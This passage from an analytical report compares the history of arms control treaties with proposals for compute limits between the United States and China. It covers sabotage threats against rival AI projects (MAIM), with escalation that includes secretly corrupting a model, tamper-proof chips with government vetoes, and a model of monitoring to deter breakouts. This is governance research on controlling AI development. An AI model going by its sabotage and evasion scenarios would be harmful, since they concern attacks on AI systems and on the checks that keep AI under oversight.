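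SALT II replaced unequal limits with equal ones, as the United States had demanded, but the Senate never voted on it. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, and they largely did until 1986, when the Reagan administration abandoned them and accused the Soviet Union of violations. SALT I's unequal freeze, which both sides had kept observing after its five-year term expired, ended at the same time.

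### Tanks: equal ceilings and very unequal cuts

Equality was hard to negotiate for conventional forces in Europe, where the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more equipment than NATO. Talks on troops in Central Europe opened in 1973, and the two sides provisionally agreed on a limit of 700,000 ground troops each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. But they could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact already had, and therefore on how many it would have to withdraw. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

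The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, succeeded because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to make much larger cuts than NATO. The treaty allowed each bloc 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 heavy artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals (Arms Control Association, *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*). It also set equal limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

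How unequal the cuts were depends on whose count one uses. In 1988 NATO counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks and 16,400 of its own. On those figures, a ceiling of 20,000 for each side required the Warsaw Pact to give up 31,500 tanks and allowed NATO to add 3,600. A few months later the Warsaw Pact counted about 59,500 of its own tanks and 30,700 of NATO's, which would have required cuts of 39,500 and 10,700. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. A limit that covered only compute in a state's own territory would have a similar loophole, because the state could use data centres abroad.

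In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute chapter, Graef credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, though some estimates are as low as 50,000. The treaty also gave states regular inspections and data exchanges, and Graef calls it historically a great success.

The treaty set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved by the time the treaty entered fully into force in November 1992. Over the next twelve years, every former Pact member outside the Soviet Union joined NATO. The treaty still counted those countries in the eastern group, so NATO's members could together hold far more than the alliance's original share. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also joined, and the treaty did not limit them at all. Russia, however, was still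 bound by limits on the treaty's northern and southern flanks, which restricted where it could put forces on its own territory.

In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the bloc limits with national ones. Russia ratified the change, but NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. In 2007 Russia demanded lower limits for NATO, did not get them, and suspended its participation. It formally withdrew in November 2023, citing NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement, and transfers of weapons, presumably to Ukraine. NATO then suspended the treaty.

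Graef traces the collapse to a deeper failure to agree on Russia's place in Europe. That seems right, but the design of the ceilings made things worse. They were nominally equal while the actual balance moved steadily against one side, and a territorial dispute held up the procedure for correcting them.

### Cuts to zero, and inequality by legal status

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides had the same ceiling of zero and gave up 100% of these missiles, but the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

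The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build as many of these missiles as it liked. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, lists the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties among the causes of growing instability.

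The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is openly unequal. It allows the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to have such weapons and forbids them to every other member. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament and all members kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

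Many members without nuclear weapons resent the bargain, and this shows at the conferences that review the NPT. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without an agreed final document. Yet almost no members have left. A state that accepts the treaty also gets some assurance that its neighbours will stay without nuclear weapons, and American or Soviet protection made the choice easier for many. These benefits would be smaller for a great power asked to accept less AI compute than its main rival.

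### New START and the absence of China

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set equal limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. This equality depended on a rule that counted each bomber as one warhead, although some could carry many more. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The United States objected to the lack of inspections but never accused Russia of exceeding the limits (WHEE, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*).

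New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that the US government wanted a better agreement that included China. President Trump called New START "badly negotiated", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that arms control was impossible without China.

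China's foreign ministry expressed regret at the treaty's end but said China would not take part in disarmament talks "at this stage", Tandon (2026) reports for the news agency AFP in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*. A ministry spokesman said that Chinese and American forces were not at the same level, so asking China to join the talks was neither fair nor reasonable.

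The numbers support the first half of that argument. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The United States and Russia together hold 83% of a world stockpile of 9,745, or around 4,000 each, which is about six and a half times China's total. Even if China passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter of either country's stockpile. But China's arsenal is growing faster than any other.

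Beijing's white paper says the states with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility and should make deep, verifiable cuts first. It says all nuclear-armed states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but doesn't give a number that would meet this test. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* criticises the formula, saying Beijing has used it to avoid serious talks.

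An equal ceiling at the New START level would not force China to cut anything, because the 1,550 limit applied to deployed warheads and China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage. China could sign and keep building for years. Its refusal suggests that it has objections besides the size of the limit. The white paper says each state should decide for itself how transparent to be, and inspections are riskier for a small force because they could show an enemy where to aim. China may also expect to bargain from a stronger position later.

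The refusal continued at the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits on weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

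This is the closest precedent for a compute agreement because it involves the same two governments, with China as the smaller party. The United States leads China in AI compute by somewhere between 7 to 1 and 14 to 1, a wider gap than in warheads. If China applied the same principle to compute, it would ask the United States to cut first. But it might not apply that principle, because its doctrine on nuclear weapons is much older and more settled than its doctrine on chips.

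### How states could leave

Finke examined how international agreements, including most of those above, come to an end and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved and its limits can stop. They mostly set out what happens if a state wants to leave early. The Washington Naval Treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and would then end for all parties if any one had given two years' notice. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but a party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states.

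START, the 1991 treaty that set equal limits on American and Soviet strategic weapons, had a 15-year term and a similar withdrawal clause that required six months' notice. New START cut the notice to three months. The CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice, which Russia gave in 2023. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving, although other states may dispute its decision. Many states still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

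For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could leave early on four months' notice. Finke chose this figure because developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, though the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one takes 12 months. Battleships of the 1930s took three or four years to build, so two years' notice gave rivals time to start building ships of their own before any new one was finished. Four months gives much less protection, especially to a state that can't get chips quickly, so the same notice period can favour the state with the larger chip industry even when the compute limits are equal.

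Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a weak example for this purpose, because Japan used its withdrawal clause at the first opportunity and would still have had reasons to leave without one.

### Do equal ceilings last longer?

People who argue about compute limits often claim that equal ceilings last longer, and that unequal ones fail because the state with the lower ceiling comes to resent them. The table shows how long states kept to each set of limits, including periods when they observed a treaty that was not in force.

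| Treaty | Limits | Period | How the limits ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Unequal ratio | 1922–1936, 14 years | Japan gave notice |
| NPT | Unequal legal status | Since 1970, 56 years | Still in force |
| SALT I freeze | Unequal | 1972–1986, 14 years | US abandoned them |
| ABM Treaty | Equal | 1972–2002, 30 years | US withdrew |
| SALT II | Equal | 1979–1986, 7 years | US abandoned them |
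| INF Treaty | Equal, at zero | 1988–2019, 31 years | US withdrew, alleging Russian violations |
| CFE Treaty | Equal between blocs | 1992–2007, 15 years | Russia suspended participation |
| START | Equal | 1994–2009, 15 years | Treaty expired |
| New START | Equal | 2011–2026, 15 years | Treaty expired |

The six equal treaties have lasted a median of 15 years and the three unequal ones 14, and the most unequal treaty has lasted longest. This list therefore doesn't support the first claim, but it doesn't clearly refute it either. START and New START ended when their own texts said they would, so their 15 years reflect the terms negotiators set rather than how stable equality was.

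Resentment explains part of what happened to the Washington ratio, but not much else about the unequal treaties. Americans disliked the SALT I numbers almost at once, but they kept to the freeze while negotiating for equal ones. States without nuclear weapons have complained about the NPT for decades, but most have stayed in. Russia left the CFE Treaty out of a grievance at least as strong as Japan's, even though that treaty set equal ceilings.

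States outside the limits seem to have mattered more. China's missiles helped to end the INF Treaty, and its growing arsenal was Washington's main reason for letting New START expire. NATO's new members undermined the CFE ceilings. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it feared attack by smaller states. In each case, two parties had agreed to equal limits, which no longer looked equal or sufficient once a third party changed the balance.

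Nine treaties are too few to estimate how much longer equal ceilings make a treaty last, and they are not independent cases. Six were agreements between Washington and Moscow, and a seventh was between the alliances they led. States also choose their ceilings, and rivals already close in strength tend to choose equal ones. If equal treaties had lasted longer, the balance of power could have been the reason, rather than the terms. The list also leaves out failed negotiations, such as the Geneva talks of 1927 and the troop talks of 1973 to 1989, which both broke down over what equality required.

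Even a few cases are enough to show that a state that is ahead will sometimes accept an equal ceiling, as Britain did in 1922 and the Soviet Union did with its tanks in 1990. Both were under heavy financial pressure, and Britain expected to lose its lead anyway. The cases also show that a great power will sometimes sign for less than its rival, as Japan did in return for limits on Pacific bases and the United States did when the freeze left out its bombers and warheads. None of the nine cases involved limits on a technology whose leader expected to pull further ahead, and many people in Washington see AI as that kind of technology.

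## Why is parity thought to stabilise a rivalry, and does the reasoning fit AI?

Supporters of equal ceilings rely on a theory that American nuclear strategists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It explains why two hostile states that can destroy each other's cities might both decide not to attack, and it depends little on the two having equal numbers of weapons.

### Secure retaliation

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that a state deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, was responding to the many Western writers who still thought, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. One journalist had claimed that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter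 put the chance of one bomber surviving at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at separate bases in very strong shelters. Any survivor would then need an order to retaliate, enough fuel to reach the enemy and a way past its air defences.

Matching the enemy's weapons doesn't remove the incentive to strike first. If two states have equal forces and each could wipe out the other's by firing first, Wohlstetter thought it would be extremely risky for either to wait, as in a Western gunfight. Two states with well-protected forces are safer, even if one has many more weapons, because the attacker would still suffer catastrophic damage.

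The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how fear makes vulnerability worse, since each side may attack only because it expects the other to attack for the same reason. He added that large equal forces can be safer than small ones. Suppose one side attacks by firing one missile at each of the other's, with a 90% chance of destroying it. If both sides start with 10 missiles, the victim can expect to have one left, but if both start with 1,000, it can expect to have 100. Schelling and Morton Halperin concluded in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that treaties should aim to reduce the incentive to attack, which might mean allowing more of some weapons. Wohlstetter warned that if the agreed forces are small and vulnerable, a state that hides a few extra weapons could gain an overwhelming advantage.

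Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, made secure retaliation official policy. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes him as saying that American forces could absorb a surprise attack and still be "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system". His department also calculated how many warheads would be enough to retaliate, and two of its former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling that to 800 would raise those figures to only 39% and 77%, because the largest targets would already be destroyed.

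Defences could do little to change this. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls directing a study of everything that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters. The study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such system with a larger attack, for less than the system cost.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why secure retaliation should also slow an arms race. A state that arms for its own protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too. States can escape this if the weapons that protect them don't threaten their rivals' defences. A missile submarine comes close, because it is hard to find and the inaccurate missiles it carried at the time were of little use for destroying the other side's missiles. A state could therefore build submarines without giving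 its rival much reason to respond.

Nuclear history supports the claim that deterrence doesn't need equal numbers. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates mutual secure retaliation to 1968, when the American stockpile was still about three times as large as the Soviet one. North Korea is a more extreme case, which the political scientist James Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet it can't safely invade, and its advantage has given it no noticeable power to stop the North Korean weapons programme.

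### What equal numbers add

Numbers do matter when forces are vulnerable. In the example above, a state that fires all its 1,000 missiles at an equal rival destroys all but 100 of the rival's missiles and has none left. With 3,000 missiles, it could fire two at each target, destroy all but about 10 and still have 1,000 in reserve. Equality therefore gives some protection against a first strike, though it matters less as each side puts more weapons in submarines or otherwise out of reach.

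The other benefits were mainly political. In 1969 the Nixon administration said it wanted "sufficiency" rather than superiority, but one of its tests for sufficiency compared the two sides. It required that the Soviet Union not be able to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than the United States could do in return. Officials worried that allies and enemies would see a lower total as weakness, whatever its military value. A rival's belief that it is ahead can cause trouble even if the belief is wrong, because the rival may act more boldly.

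An equal number is also easy to agree on. Schelling observed that people who must coordinate often settle on an answer that stands out, such as an even split. Once negotiators accept that one side may have 20% more, they have no obvious reason to refuse 30%. Equal totals are also easier to defend at home, as the Senate's reaction to the unequal missile freeze of 1972 showed.

A different rule could also provide some of these benefits. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China, by contrast, should negotiate now because it is behind in AI and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. A state in that position might accept an unequal limit if it made an attack less likely.

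### The case against equality

Power transition theory predicts that equality makes war more likely. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed the theory in *World Politics* (1958), thought a dominant state keeps the peace because weaker states know they would lose a war. War becomes more likely when a state that dislikes the existing order grows nearly as strong as the leader, and both think they could win. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980) by comparing the national output of the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975. They found no wars in the four cases where the powers were clearly unequal, or in the six where they were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases where one was overtaking the other led to war.

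Twenty cases is a very small sample, but Stuart Bremer found something similar in a much larger one. His *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 observations. Pairs in which one state was far stronger were less likely to go to war, even after he allowed for whether they were neighbours, allies or democracies.

The wars in Organski and Kugler's data came when one power was overtaking another. An equal compute ceiling would probably bring China closer to the United States, which could be dangerous on this theory, but a ceiling that both sides obeyed would stop China from overtaking in compute. The risky times would be while China was catching up and after either side exceeded the ceiling. Nuclear weapons also did not exist for most of the years in either study, and a challenger that expects to lose its cities has much less reason to fight,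 however strong its economy.

Other critics of parity argue that superiority helps even between nuclear powers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on Wohlstetter's essay, took his warning as a reason for American strength to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Matthew Kroenig developed a later version of the argument in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). In a crisis, he argues, each side runs a growing risk of nuclear war to make the other back down, and the state that would suffer less in such a war can run more risk. He examined 20 crises between nuclear powers, counting each pair of opponents from both sides, for a total of 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its main goals a little more than half the time, compared with about one time in six for the state with fewer.

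Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They collected 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time and other states about a third. The two studies measure different things, since a state can win a crisis just by defending what it already has. Kroenig's sample is also small, and the United States, which was often the superior side, had other advantages that could explain its success. Superiority may help in some crises, but these results are weak evidence that a lead in a different technology would too.

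The best-known statistical support for mutual deterrence also has problems. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus studied pairs of states from 1885 to 2000 and found that war was far less likely when both had nuclear weapons, and somewhat more likely when only one did. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They noted that Rauchhaus's estimate implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which is hard to believe given how few such pairs exist. Using methods better suited to rare events, they found no significant effect. Even if Rauchhaus's result held, it would not show that equal numbers of weapons keep the peace, because he counted a pair as symmetric whenever both states had any nuclear weapons.

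### Does extra compute stop mattering?

Additional warheads lose value because the attacker runs out of cities, but compute has no such obvious limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, whether a developer goes from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP or from 10^26 to 10^27. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so the return on a single chip falls, but capability doesn't level off the way McNamara's figures did. A government therefore can't name an amount of compute beyond which more would be useless.

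A lead may even grow by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Whoever started first would have better AI researchers, which would build still better ones. At the recent sixfold yearly growth in efficiency, a follower whose methods are seven months behind needs 2.8 times as much compute to match the leader. If research went twice as fast, efficiency would grow 36-fold a year and the same lag would require eight times as much compute, so the follower would be further behind even though it had not slowed down.

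Others doubt that the lead would become so large. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that capabilities may keep improving in manageable steps and that China could probably steal the leader's models. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to come through many small advances that reach different fields at different times. New weapons and drugs would still need testing and manufacture, which would give the follower time to respond.

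The answer probably depends on what a state wants compute for. If it mainly wants better AI research, it is hard to say how much is enough, so the idea of sufficiency fits badly. If it only wants to survive, much less may be enough, because it already has other ways to deter an attack.

### Nuclear weapons as the follower's guarantee

The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither needs AI chips to do so. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, is unlikely to change this. To make a nuclear rival helpless, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If an attack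 had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37%.

The defender could also adapt. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys or choose its plans at random so that even a very intelligent machine couldn't predict them. If the attacker's missile defences became too good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that none of this would help if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he considers such control far-fetched.

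If Fearon is right, an unequal compute limit wouldn't leave China open to invasion, just as having fewer warheads than the United States doesn't leave North Korea open to it. China would still have reason to object, because an economy several times more productive, or much better cyberweapons, could give the United States a great deal of influence without an invasion. His argument also applies only to a state whose forces are hard to destroy, so China might want to make its stored warheads more secure before it accepted a large and lasting disadvantage in AI.

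Unlike Fearon, Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, through better missile defences, cyberweapons or inventions that nobody has thought of. No experiment can settle this. Fearon has the better argument about known technologies, but his reasoning can't rule out an unknown one, and governments may act on the fear of it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government would respond to AGI, in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive measures. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American attack before China finishes its military build-up. Beijing might respond by trying to take control of the Taiwan Strait and, with it, the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

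Data centres are more like Wohlstetter's exposed bombers. They are few, large and hot, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that companies can't easily put them underground. Two states with equal numbers of exposed data centres might each be tempted to hit the other's first. Equal ceilings wouldn't remove that temptation, although dispersal and spare capacity might. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this kind of resilience to the United States, together with ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. It proposes no limit on the pace of AI. Mazarr would add formal promises by both governments not to attack each other's AI projects. Resilience has a drawback for a treaty, however, because measures that protect data centres from attack can also hide a secret training run.

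### What rivals can see

From the 1960s, satellites could count missile silos, so each side had a fair idea of what the other had. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing or how good the developer's methods are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it much harder to follow a rival's progress than supporters of AI deterrence assume. Even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

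Analysts draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each side can only guess what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments careless. The uncertainty also makes equal compute limits less reassuring than equal numbers of silos were, because a government that sees its rival obeying the limit still can't tell whether the rival has found a much better way to use its compute.

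### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different source of stability, the threat of sabotage. They expect that if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project out of fear. If all states understand this, none should try to get far ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which either nuclear power could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

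*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a model, and finally to destroying data centres or chip factories. It suggests that such a standoff may be the default outcome. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports this with a simple model of the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but if they choose only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to hold back, and later versions of the model allow for repeated choices.

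Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The nuclear balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM needs both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They say MAIM depends on preemption rather than retaliation, so a state doesn't need forces that can survive an attack, and the threat works even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

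Hendrycks and Khoja have a harder time saying when a state should attack. They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that proposed the 10^24 FLOP limit, replies that AI is taking over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. But a rival's progress in AI research may not be as obvious as a blackout.

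MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises MIRI describes, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a delay has value, and that a state that spends money on protecting its project has less for research. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but slowing a race is much less than the word "assured" implies.

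Attackers would also have to consider the response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

Unequal compute makes the threat more tempting for the follower but also less reliable. Suppose again that the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. The follower has less to lose if both start destroying data centres. But if its attack did no better than Stuxnet, the leader would still have 89 units, nearly nine times as much as the follower. The follower would do better to attack only the cluster training the most dangerous model, if it could find it. The leader could also use its better AI to strengthen its computer security, so the threat would weaken as the gap grew. That gives the follower a reason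 to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

A comment posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM by arguing that the gap between states makes them want to attack. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. On that view, sabotage is a poor substitute for parity, because threatening it is safest when the rivals are already close.

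MIRI would rather set the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily. This would amount to a compute cap backed by a threat of force, and Plan A also includes a threat to destroy data centres. The parties would still have to decide whether the cap should be the same for both.

### Chips that need a rival's permission

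A less violent way to stop a rival's training run would be to build the veto into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could add up the FLOP in a training run across many chips and report only whether the total was below the limit. It could also block any large training job that lacked digital signatures from several governments. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

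Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two forms of veto. In the simpler one, each side could switch off much of the other's AI compute by refusing to renew its operating licence. The more precise one would cover only new kinds of training runs or much larger uses of existing models, but would be harder to build. They don't expect states to use the veto often. Its purpose is to give the trailing state leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share technology. They compare it to MAIM, but without explosions.

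Both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own checking processor, and the chip would run only if the two processors agreed. Inspectors could also test random samples from the factory. Testing one device in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought some version was feasible, but said that engineers still had several technical problems to solve and that early versions might have to be less secure.

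A veto doesn't depend on how many chips a state has. The follower with 10 units could block the leader's next large run as easily as the leader could block the follower's. This kind of equality, which a compute ratio can't provide, might make an unequal limit easier for China to accept. The United States would find the arrangement much harder to accept, because if both sides switched off everything, the leader would lose 100 units and the follower 10. The follower could therefore threaten a shutdown while risking a tenth as much.

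Aarne and Petrie expect leaders and followers to want different promises for this reason. A leader would rather keep its lead and promise that its AI won't threaten other states' survival, for example by agreeing not to develop weapons that could defeat their nuclear forces. A follower would rather have a guarantee that the leader won't get too far ahead, and should ask for it before its own bargaining position gets worse. The leader's promise would also be very hard to verify, since inspectors would have to look for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

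Like a per-run ceiling, a veto over large runs would let the leader use its other chips for research, and Aarne and Petrie point out that these could run AI research assistants. Older chips without the device would also be outside the veto system. If 5% of each side's compute were outside it, the leader would have 5 uncontrolled units, half the follower's entire stock, and the follower would have 0.5. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the system gradually by producing new ones without the device. Its rival would have time to respond, but could catch up only if it had enough chip factories.

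## Is a limit easier or harder to keep between near equals?

Any state that accepts a limit risks a breakout, in which its rival secretly or suddenly exceeds what they agreed. The state's safety depends on the response window, the time it has to detect and answer the breakout before the rival's advantage becomes decisive. An equal ceiling would probably bring China's compute closer to America's, so it matters whether near equals have more or less time to respond than unequal rivals.

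*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses this question with a model of a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The pause starts once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both sides then stop improving their best AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and several of the model's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote Plan A. A limit on compute per training run would have much the same effect as the pause if it fell fast enough to hold capability constant, because it would also let chip stocks grow.

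### How long the follower needs to catch up

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and model outputs, closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, a gap of G shrinks by a + δG a month. Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

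T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. Suppose u is 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and δ is 13% a month. The follower then takes ln(4.9)/0.13, or about 12 months, to catch up. That is twice its six-month lag, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer and must rely more on its own slow research. A follower that started at the same speed but relied only on its own research would catch up in six months.

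In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute and capability grow. He sets the model to give the same 12-month catch-up time, which implies that diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, which follows from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower about six months behind would need roughly a year to catch a leader that had stopped.

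### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. These figures assume that survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4, and that each country expects half the control if they race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

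Since a successful breakout is worth more than pausing, the countries need monitoring. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a country cheated, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−mw). If monitoring exposes it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating is then worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average, while pausing is worth 2.5. Pausing is at least as good when e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

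Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause over a race, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Gan's condition for a voluntary agreement is that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Combining the two limits gives the shortest window that can support an agreement:

0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

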